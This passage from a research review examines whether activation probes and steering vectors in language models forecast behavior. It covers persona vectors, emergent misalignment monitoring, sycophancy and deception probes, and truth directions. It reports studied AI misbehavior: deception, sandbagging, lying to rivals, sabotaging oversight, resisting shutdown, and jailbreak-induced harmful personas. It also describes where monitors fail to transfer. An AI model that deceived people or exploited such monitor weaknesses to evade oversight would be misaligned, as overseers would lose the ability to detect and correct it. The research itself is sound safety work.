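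A head that suppresses a rule still has a causal effect on it, so ranking components by the size of their effect, whatever its sign, would have kept these heads. The stronger counterexample comes from another task, in which 79 small models turned English statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary gave the correct question on the training sentences. Models with heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary usually followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Ablating those heads left the behavior essentially unchanged, so any causal filter would have discarded a good predictor.

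In the parentheses models, an ablation's effect on familiar data was also a poor guide to its effect on new data. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If language models behave the same way, researchers who test directions only on familiar prompts will miss some that matter on unfamiliar ones.

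Li and colleagues contrast their results with Huang and colleagues' and conclude that some causal experiments can mislead researchers about which structures are predictive. However, the two studies forecast different things. A head's presence in a model is the same for every prompt, so it can't be used to rank prompts by risk the way Huang and colleagues' scores can. It can indicate what the model learned in training even if the head takes no part in the computation. Such signs could be used to compare several trained versions of a model, but monitoring a single deployed model requires a score that changes from one conversation to the next.

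Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretations partly by whether they predict new behavior. They say attention patterns fail this standard and probes may meet it. The results on parentheses and questions conflict with their view of attention patterns, at least for small models on artificial tasks.

### Correctness directions on other datasets

Changing the dataset is a harder test than changing the wording of a known task. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied directions for correctness in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a question followed by a prewritten right or wrong answer and read the activation at the last token. On TruthfulQA, their probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

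The same directions passed a causal test. In Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues added or subtracted the probe's direction while the model answered 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. Subtracting it raised the error rate from 56 to 61 percent, and adding it lowered the rate to 52 percent. The total difference was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one for a random direction. Results were similar in five other models, with effects between 2.8 and 10 points across all six. They also erased the direction, after which the probe could no longer detect correctness. This shows only that the probe depends on it, because they measured the probe's accuracy and not the model's answers.

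Probes fitted on TruthfulQA did badly on other datasets. Averaged over science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims, their AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Qwen2-7B had the highest average, down from 0.90 on TruthfulQA. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, which has a different format, the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The models also represented correctness in HaluEval, but along a different direction. A probe fitted to HaluEval scored 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA (absolute cosine similarity 0.08).

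Successful steering along a direction on one dataset did not indicate that a probe fitted on that dataset would distinguish correct from incorrect answers on another. The transfer tests used probes in a five-dimensional subspace rather than the exact steering vector, so their results could differ somewhat. The labels also describe answers that the researchers supplied. A probe that fails to recognize a wrong answer in a new dataset might still forecast what the model itself would say, although nothing in the study suggests that it would.

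Fitting on several datasets helped much more. When Cho and colleagues trained the probes jointly on three datasets and tested them on a held-out one, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. In Mistral-7B it rose from 0.39 to 0.81. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, but they were both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

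Cho and colleagues ran all their interventions on the dataset used for fitting and list causal transfer between datasets as untested, so it is unknown whether the TruthfulQA direction would still steer answers to science questions. If it wouldn't, the failure to transfer would reflect a change in what the model uses to answer, and steering on a few questions from the new dataset might have given a warning. If it would, the direction would be another example of one that changes answers when used for steering but does little to predict which answers are right.

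## Using steering directions to predict later behavior

Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA directions changed a model's answers but did little to identify right answers elsewhere. Other researchers build directions mainly to control a model's character, such as how sycophantic or malicious it is. They then use the same directions to predict what the model will do in its next reply or after more training.

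### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known of these directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that don't. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. Another model rated the responses from 0 to 100, and they kept the pairs in which the encouraged response scored at least 50 and the discouraged one scored below 50. They averaged each response's activations over all its tokens, then took the mean difference across these pairs as the vector.

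Sun and Zhang then added multiples of this vector while the model played economic games. In one game, the model decided how much of $100 to give another player. Its average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 when they added three times the vector. Subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector made the model's offers more generous again.

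A researcher can forecast a trait by taking the model's activation before the response begins and projecting it onto the trait's persona vector. Chen and colleagues found that this score correlates with how strongly the response shows the trait. They also found that the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) correlates with how strongly the model shows the trait afterwards. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that as models train on number sequences from a teacher model with a trait, their activations align more and more closely with the teacher's trait vector. When the teacher is neutral, the alignment stays at about 0.1.

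These results show that a steering direction can forecast later behavior. To show that it forecasts better than a probe chosen only for accuracy, researchers would have to compare the two. They would also have to compare the direction's scores with the model's behavior, not just with its prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) finds that persona scores rise linearly with the trait level specified in the system prompt. This validates the scores as a measure of the instruction but not of behavior, because the model may not follow the instruction.

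How well a steering direction predicts later behavior also depends on which behavior is measured. When Sun and Zhang steered the model toward forgiveness, its responses received higher forgiveness ratings in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal, for instance, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. A score that predicts forgiving language could therefore be wrong about how much money the model sends.

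A persona vector may also be almost the same direction as a probe. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with logistic regression directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. If two directions are this close, the one that passed a steering test can't predict much better than the other, unless the activations vary a lot along the small part in which they differ. The two kinds of direction are not always this close, since Sadeghi and Becker's best reading directions classified truth and sentiment much better than the mean difference did.

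### Forecasting the next turn

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast from one turn of a conversation to the next. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as an editor or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it acts as its usual assistant, minus its average activation when it plays the roles. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a jailbreak assigned them a harmful persona. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from falling below a set value along the axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on ability tests.

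Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with a role and a harmless question, and computed the score from the model's first reply. They then tried 440 different harmful questions as the second turn of each conversation. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. A linear forecast from the score would therefore explain 15 to 27 percent of the variance in the harmful-response rate.

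Replies near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones. Scores far from that end were harder to interpret. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A probe fitted to the harmful-response rates might have learned this difference, but the test didn't include one. A text-only baseline would also be useful, because in other conversations a regression on the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's score. Much of what the axis measures may therefore be predictable from the user's words.

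### Persona features and misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports producing it in GPT-4o with insecure code and with incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health and law. To find what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues split its activations into 2.1 million learned features with a network called a sparse autoencoder.

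Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of responses coherent. Subtracting these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by average rise and responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

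The change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although those models scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad, so the feature gave an early warning of what more bad data would do. For the models with 5 percent bad data, it was a false alarm unless they misbehaved in ways the test missed.

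The test did miss some misbehavior in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0 percent, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. This is only one example, but it suggests that a causally tested direction can flag behavior different from the kind used to find it.

The perfect separation is less impressive because Wang and colleagues first selected features whose activation had risen in misaligned models, and many of those models also appear in the comparison. Only then did they test the features by steering. Nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature but were not among the ten that steered most strongly. If those nine separate the models equally well, the steering test added nothing to detection. The main results don't report how well those nine separate the models, and they don't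 include a probe chosen only for accuracy.

The steering test may still help predict the kind of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on satirical answers. It was also more active in models that gave more satirical answers, although this result comes from only one training run per dataset.

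*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the steering results in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62 percent and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. This is more evidence that such features can control behavior, but it doesn't show that they can forecast it.

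### A comparison with directions fitted to labels

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They computed a mean-difference direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the layer by how strongly the directions steered each model while its text stayed coherent. During fine-tuning, they regularly saved checkpoints (copies of the model) and measured how far each checkpoint's average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

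Nghiem and colleagues then used a regression to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. They fitted it on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scorable answers were misaligned.

| Measure | Regression | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
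| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven directions fitted to labels | Ridge | 0.960 | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' "evil" vector | Ridge | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |

The trait directions did best overall, but only with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn thresholds. With ridge regression, the directions fitted to misalignment labels had a higher AUROC than the trait directions or the persona vector. Even the size of the shift, which uses no direction, had a higher AUROC than the persona vector. However, the table reports the fitted directions with whichever regression missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, so a random forest would not have reduced their misses. Directions fixed before anyone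 saw a label may be safer to combine with a flexible regression.

Nghiem and colleagues used steering only to choose which layer to use, so these results don't isolate the value of a causal test. A random forest using seven style directions, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints. They built these directions in much the same way, and the directions would probably steer style. The relevance of the traits is therefore more likely to have helped than the ability to steer in general.

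The monitor also gave little advance notice. Of 24 fine-tuning runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misalignment rate passed 6 percent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It could, however, detect the change without answers to any test questions.

With a random forest, the honesty direction alone missed 2.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints, while the persona vector missed 14.7 percent, so the number of directions doesn't explain why the persona vector did worse. The two represent different traits, and Nghiem and colleagues also built them from different activations, using the last token of the prompt for the honesty direction and the tokens of finished responses for the persona vector.

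Researchers can also forecast a model's traits after fine-tuning without using its activations. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to show one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the other traits changed. Training for cooperation, for example, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning other models in the same way gave the best forecast of these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Using a system prompt to ask a model to show the trait, then measuring its other traits, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35.

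The system-prompt forecast is a natural baseline for persona vectors because researchers usually build those vectors from responses to system prompts. A persona vector should predict side effects better than those responses alone do.

### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a direction built from finished answers is suitable for forecasting. The study used four models that write out their reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. The six behaviors studied were preferring a smaller immediate reward, seeking wealth, resisting shutdown, complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in the input, and siding with users whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

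A single reply shows only one outcome, so Kortukov and colleagues estimated the probability of each behavior. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and split them into sentences. After each sentence, they had the model finish the reply again, usually ten times, and counted how often the behavior occurred:

P(behavior after sentence k) = completions with the behavior / all completions

Depending on the model and behavior, 23 to 88 percent of prompts led to both outcomes across the ten original replies. Small differences in wording could affect the outcome. In one case, the model complied with a harmful request 70 percent of the time after a first sentence that began with "Okay" and 40 percent of the time after one that began with "Alright".

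They then trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 percent accuracy, exceeding 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. These averages include sentences in the final answer, where the outcome is easier to see.

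Accuracy can also be high just because one outcome is common. In a later experiment, gpt-oss-20b made the wealth-seeking choice only 7.7 percent of the time without steering, so always predicting the other choice would have been right in over 90 percent of replies. The average error in the predicted probability is a better guide. It was about 0.1 to 0.2 for the three behaviors tested with free-form answers and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones. In every combination, the probe's error was smaller than the error from always predicting the average probability.

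For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on activations from the final answer, which researchers usually use to build steering vectors. This probe was worse at predicting the outcome for all six behaviors. The difference was largest early in the reasoning, shrank toward the end, and nearly vanished in the final answer.

They explain this by distinguishing detection features, which respond to a behavior already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do later. Suppose an activation in the Canberra conversation has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within flips and within holds. The first tracks what is already in the reply, and the second tracks whether the model is likely to flip or hold. In final answers, the average is (2, 1) for flips and (−2, −1) for holds. Early in the reasoning, the model hasn't stated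 a position, so the averages are (0, 1) for flips and (0, −1) for holds.

| Training data | Direction | AUROC early in reasoning | AUROC in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | (2, 1) | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| Early reasoning | (0, 1) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A researcher who tested both directions on final answers would choose (2, 1), but early in the reasoning, most of that direction's weight is on a coordinate that doesn't yet distinguish flips from holds and only adds noise.

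Both of Kortukov and colleagues' directions are probes, so their experiment tests the effect of where the training data came from, not whether causal validation helps. The probe trained on the whole reply also had more activations to learn from, which may partly explain its lead. They steered with a mean-difference vector computed from final answers but compared only the two probes' forecasts, so we don't know how well the steering vector itself would have predicted the outcome.

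They also used probes to control the models, by generating ten candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behavior. In the DeepSeek model, this raised the share of answers that preferred the immediate reward from 46 percent to 89 percent, or lowered it to 5 percent. The forecasts are therefore good enough to choose between sentences. But the method doesn't edit the activations directly, and the probes in this experiment were nonlinear, so the experiment didn't test whether adding a probe's direction to the activations would change the behavior.

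The result is a reason for caution with persona vectors, because researchers commonly build them from whole responses, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does for 53 traits. Such a vector can steer well even if much of its weight is on signs of the trait that appear only after the response begins. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this problem by fitting their flip direction at the last token before the reply, where they also made the forecast.

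### Features that respond to inputs and features that affect outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a related distinction among sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most favors when they convert it directly into next-token scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the best-ranked token on the list after the neutral words "In my experience,":

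output score = (1 − r/V) p after amplification − (1 − r/V) p before

Here p is that token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature for hair in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and led the model to write sensible sentences about hair. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both.

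Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improved results on a standard steering test two- to threefold over scores from an earlier study. In their own runs, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, a factor of about 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by their correlation with a behavior is not the best way to steer.

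Arad and colleagues measured steering and did not test forecasts. A low output score would be a poor reason to reject a feature for forecasting, because the score covers only the next token and a fixed list of words. A model that gives in to the user might switch from Canberra to Sydney in one conversation and from Ottawa to Toronto in another. A feature for giving in could contribute to both switches and still have a low output score, because the words differ. Such a feature might also lie in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature and Kortukov and colleagues trained their probes.

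## Transfer of probes to behaviors absent from training

Some studies fit a direction on one kind of dishonesty or sycophancy and test it on another, which is close to testing forecasts of unseen behavior. However, most of them apply the direction to finished replies or prewritten statements, so they test whether it can be used to detect a behavior rather than predict one. Only some also steer the model along the direction to test whether it affects the behavior.

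### Truth directions in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", to fit directions in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then tested the directions on statements about other subjects or in other forms. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements classified new kinds of statements about as accurately as logistic regression in the two larger models, but less accurately in the smallest.

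They also steered the two larger models while the models judged whether Spanish words had the stated English meanings. They had not fitted any of the directions to translations. Their measure was

effect = (P after steering − P before) / (P for the opposite kind of statement − P before)

where P is the average probability of answering TRUE minus that of answering FALSE. An effect of 1 means that steering makes the model accept false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones, or reject true ones as confidently as it rejects false ones. The table averages these two cases.

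| Direction fitted on | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

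In the 13B model, the mean difference had two to five times the effect of the logistic direction in the first four rows, yet it did not classify new statements noticeably better. (Canceling noise helps a logistic direction read but not steer, as explained earlier.)

For the last row, Marks and Tegmark used text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The difference between the mean activations for these two kinds of text steered the 13B model's judgments of translations fairly well. But on statements where the likely ending tends to be false, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", probes fitted to likelihood did worse than chance at telling true from false. The steering test did not reveal this problem because likely translations are nearly always true (the correlation between likelihood and truth is 0.95). A direction for the wrong property can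 therefore pass a causal test if the test data contain the same misleading association.

### From one kind of lie to another

Ying and colleagues studied transfer among five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

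The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandoned its answer to a science or math question when a user with expert credentials gave a different one. The second was the pretended dishonesty from the earlier example of a reversed probe, where the probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

The model's training history also affected transfer. With slightly different probe settings, probes fitted on four of the truth types reached 0.62 on the first kind of lying in the chat model and 0.74 in the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant.

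Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie doesn't make it reliable at detecting other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training and 0.67 on new kinds. Adding more training data of the same kind lowered the average on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did well on every one. The model therefore contains a direction that works across all of them, but finding it required labeled examples of each kind of lie.

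They then separated general directions from specific ones. To find the general directions, they fitted a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. To find the specific directions, they fitted probes to single domains in the activations that remained. The first general direction was 85 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. The specific directions were accurate on their own domains and near chance on the others.

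For the causal test, Ying and colleagues applied the same procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and steered it on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. A researcher who selected directions by this effect would have kept the ones that don't transfer.

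These effects are small, and the factual questions favor directions fitted on facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one, so steering on questions where the model gives in to a user might have produced a different ranking. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine several specific ones that the model uses separately, which would make it useful for monitoring but not for control. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also finds that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

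### Two kinds of sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* measures both detection and steering on a behavior that was not used for fitting. In its conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the model disagrees, and the user objects. The model shows factual sycophancy if it then accepts the false claim, as in the Canberra case, and opinion sycophancy if it adopts the user's opinion after first taking a neutral position.

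The study trained logistic probes on the activation at the end of the model's reply and steered with mean differences. The last column shows how far steering could move the rate of sycophantic replies, from its lowest to its highest value.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Probe AUROC | Steering range, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 64 |
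| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | Factual | 0.91 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | Factual | 0.70 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | Opinion | 0.92 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | Opinion | 0.61 | 19 |

Probes and steering vectors both transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The two steering vectors were similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and nearly perpendicular in Llama (−0.11). This fits the idea that a probe transfers when the model uses the same direction for both behaviors. But the steering effect on the training behavior was a poor guide to whether the probe would transfer. Llama's opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy by 59 points and Gemma's factual vector moved factual sycophancy by 68, yet the corresponding probes scored 0.70 and 0.91, respectively, on the other kind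 of sycophancy.

Steering on the new behavior did reveal the difference, but it requires collecting and labeling replies that show that behavior. A researcher can use those labels to fit a better probe instead. In Llama, a probe trained on half of each dataset reached 0.92 on both kinds of sycophancy, with no more examples in total than the original probes.

A direction may also steer one behavior because it is specific to that behavior. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) found separate mean-difference directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Steering with these directions could strengthen or weaken each behavior without affecting the other two. If a direction changes agreement but not praise, there is little reason to expect it to forecast praise.

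### Ranking directions by steering and by transfer

Bajwa and Poesio's study allows a direct but small comparison of rankings. They built five probes each for deception, sycophancy, and whether a conversation has high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model with three of the five: a mean-difference direction and a logistic direction, both averaged over tokens, and an attention probe, a logistic probe that also learns which tokens to weight most.

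Their main steering measure was similar to Marks and Tegmark's. They showed the model a conversation without the property, asked whether the property was present, and measured how far steering moved the answer toward "yes". On this measure, the three directions ranked in the same order on familiar and new data.

| New test data | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, logistic | AUROC, attention | Order by steering, strongest first |
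|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.989 | Mean difference, attention, logistic |
| Deception: Roleplaying | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 | Mean difference, attention, logistic |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 | Mean difference, attention, logistic |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 | Attention, mean difference, logistic |

The ranking of the three directions by steering matched their ranking by AUROC for AI Liar, but was the reverse of it for Roleplaying and the high-stakes conversations. For sycophancy, the best detector ranked first in both, but the other two were swapped. Kendall's τ is therefore 1, −1, −1 and 0.33, an average of −0.17. The match on AI Liar is weak evidence because that dataset has only 54 examples and its three AUROCs differ by at most 0.018.

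Where AUROC on familiar data could rank the directions, it predicted their order on new data better than steering did. For sycophancy, the order was the same on familiar and new data, and for high stakes, only the top two directions were swapped. For deception, all three directions had an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, so AUROC could not rank them. Another criterion would be most useful in this case, but ranking them by steering gave the correct order on only one of the two new deception datasets.

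This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Bajwa and Poesio refitted each direction at the layers they used for steering. For high stakes, they steered at layers 6 to 10 but read the scores at layer 20, and for sycophancy they read the scores at layer 19. For these two properties, the steering and scoring vectors therefore differ, and the results compare methods of building a direction rather than individual vectors. Second, the new data mostly show the same property in a different setting rather than a new kind of behavior.

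Steering also changed the model's judgments much more than its own replies. When another model rated the replies on new data, the ratings hardly changed in most conditions. The main exception was steering with the mean difference for sycophancy. At one strength, it raised the average rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, although the replies became much less coherent. For sycophancy, the mean difference had the largest effect on these ratings but the lowest AUROC of the three.

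### Better transfer without interventions

Two other methods improve transfer by restricting a probe to part of the activation space, without testing whether that part affects behavior. Both start from principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions in character. For deception, they used eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and the ordinary assistant. They averaged the activations for each character, much as other researchers do to build persona vectors. They then computed the principal components of these averages and trained probes on only the scores for the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a skeptic.

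Among five deception datasets and among five sycophancy datasets, the restricted probes transferred better than probes trained on full activations for most pairs, with the largest gains where the full probes had done badly. Some restricted probes did worse on the dataset used to train them. Components computed from both sets of characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, but those characters showed both behaviors, so neither behavior was completely new to the method.

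The test sets for sycophancy had only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 positive and 20 negative cases, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pair. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found broadly similar results.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using lies told in role-play. They tested the probes on reports that conceal insider trading, denials of insider trading under questioning, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations and compared ways to choose among them.

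| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labeled test behavior | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the middle row, another language model examined the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to carry over to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in each of two runs. This step used no examples from the new domains. On denials of insider trading, the full probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve.

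The last row is an upper bound because it uses labels from the new behavior to choose the components, although the probe's weights still come only from role-play. This method needed 14 or 15 components on average. Probes restricted to the components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than probes using full activations, which suggests the original probe relied mainly on features of role-play.

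Neither study steered with the selected components or ablated them. The gains show that researchers can improve transfer without a causal test, but the model may still use the components they kept. Steering with Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, which inspired the persona method, does change behavior.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how narrow training data can fail to determine what a probe measures. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a question from someone who claims to be an ally or a rival. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

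| Speaker | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the bit and the expected answer are always equal. A researcher who fits a probe to them can't tell which of the two it measures, however accurate it is. With rivals they are always opposite, so for such a probe

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

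Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted on both groups had an AUROC of 1.000. In Qwen2.5-14B, which lied because of an instruction, the figures were 0.019 and 1.000. An AUROC near 0 therefore doesn't show that the truth is hidden or lost inside a model. The probes fitted only on allies didn't reverse in a Llama model and a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the true bit was. They scored 0.815 and 0.969.

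The mixed probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, so its training data already covered lying to rivals. Jayabahu also tried a harder test, in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers instead of reading it in the prompt. The mixed direction from the original task, applied without refitting, fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, although new probes reached 1.000. Mixing allies and rivals had removed one ambiguity but did not make the probe transfer to the harder task.

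The mixed direction was better than the direction fitted only on allies for reading the truth, but weaker for steering. At doses up to about 9 percent of the typical length of an activation, the mixed direction had no clear effect in either of two Gemma models, one trained to lie and one instructed to lie. At layer 32 of the instructed model, with larger doses of up to about 1.4 times the typical length, the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1 ranged from 37 to 52 percent with the mixed direction and from 16 to 93 percent with the ally-only direction.

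In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful over the same range. At layer 24 of the instructed model, however, both directions could fully control the answer at high doses. Jayabahu also tried ablation, but the result was uninformative because new probes could still partly recover the bit afterwards.

These results count against choosing a truth detector by its steering effect, but the directions rank differently when the goal is to forecast the model's answer. The reward-trained Gemma model gave the expected answer to every rival, so the probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for what the model was about to say. The direction with the larger causal effect predicted the answer better, but it was an ordinary logistic probe that Jayabahu had not selected by intervention. The forecast also came from the final layer, just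 before a one-letter answer, where the output is nearly determined.

### Causal effect or varied training data

A direction may transfer well because the model uses it, or because the training data were varied enough that misleading cues did not correlate with the behavior. If causal effect matters more, then among directions fitted to the same data, those that steer better should also transfer better. If variety matters more, training on more varied data should improve transfer even when the steering effect stays the same or falls.

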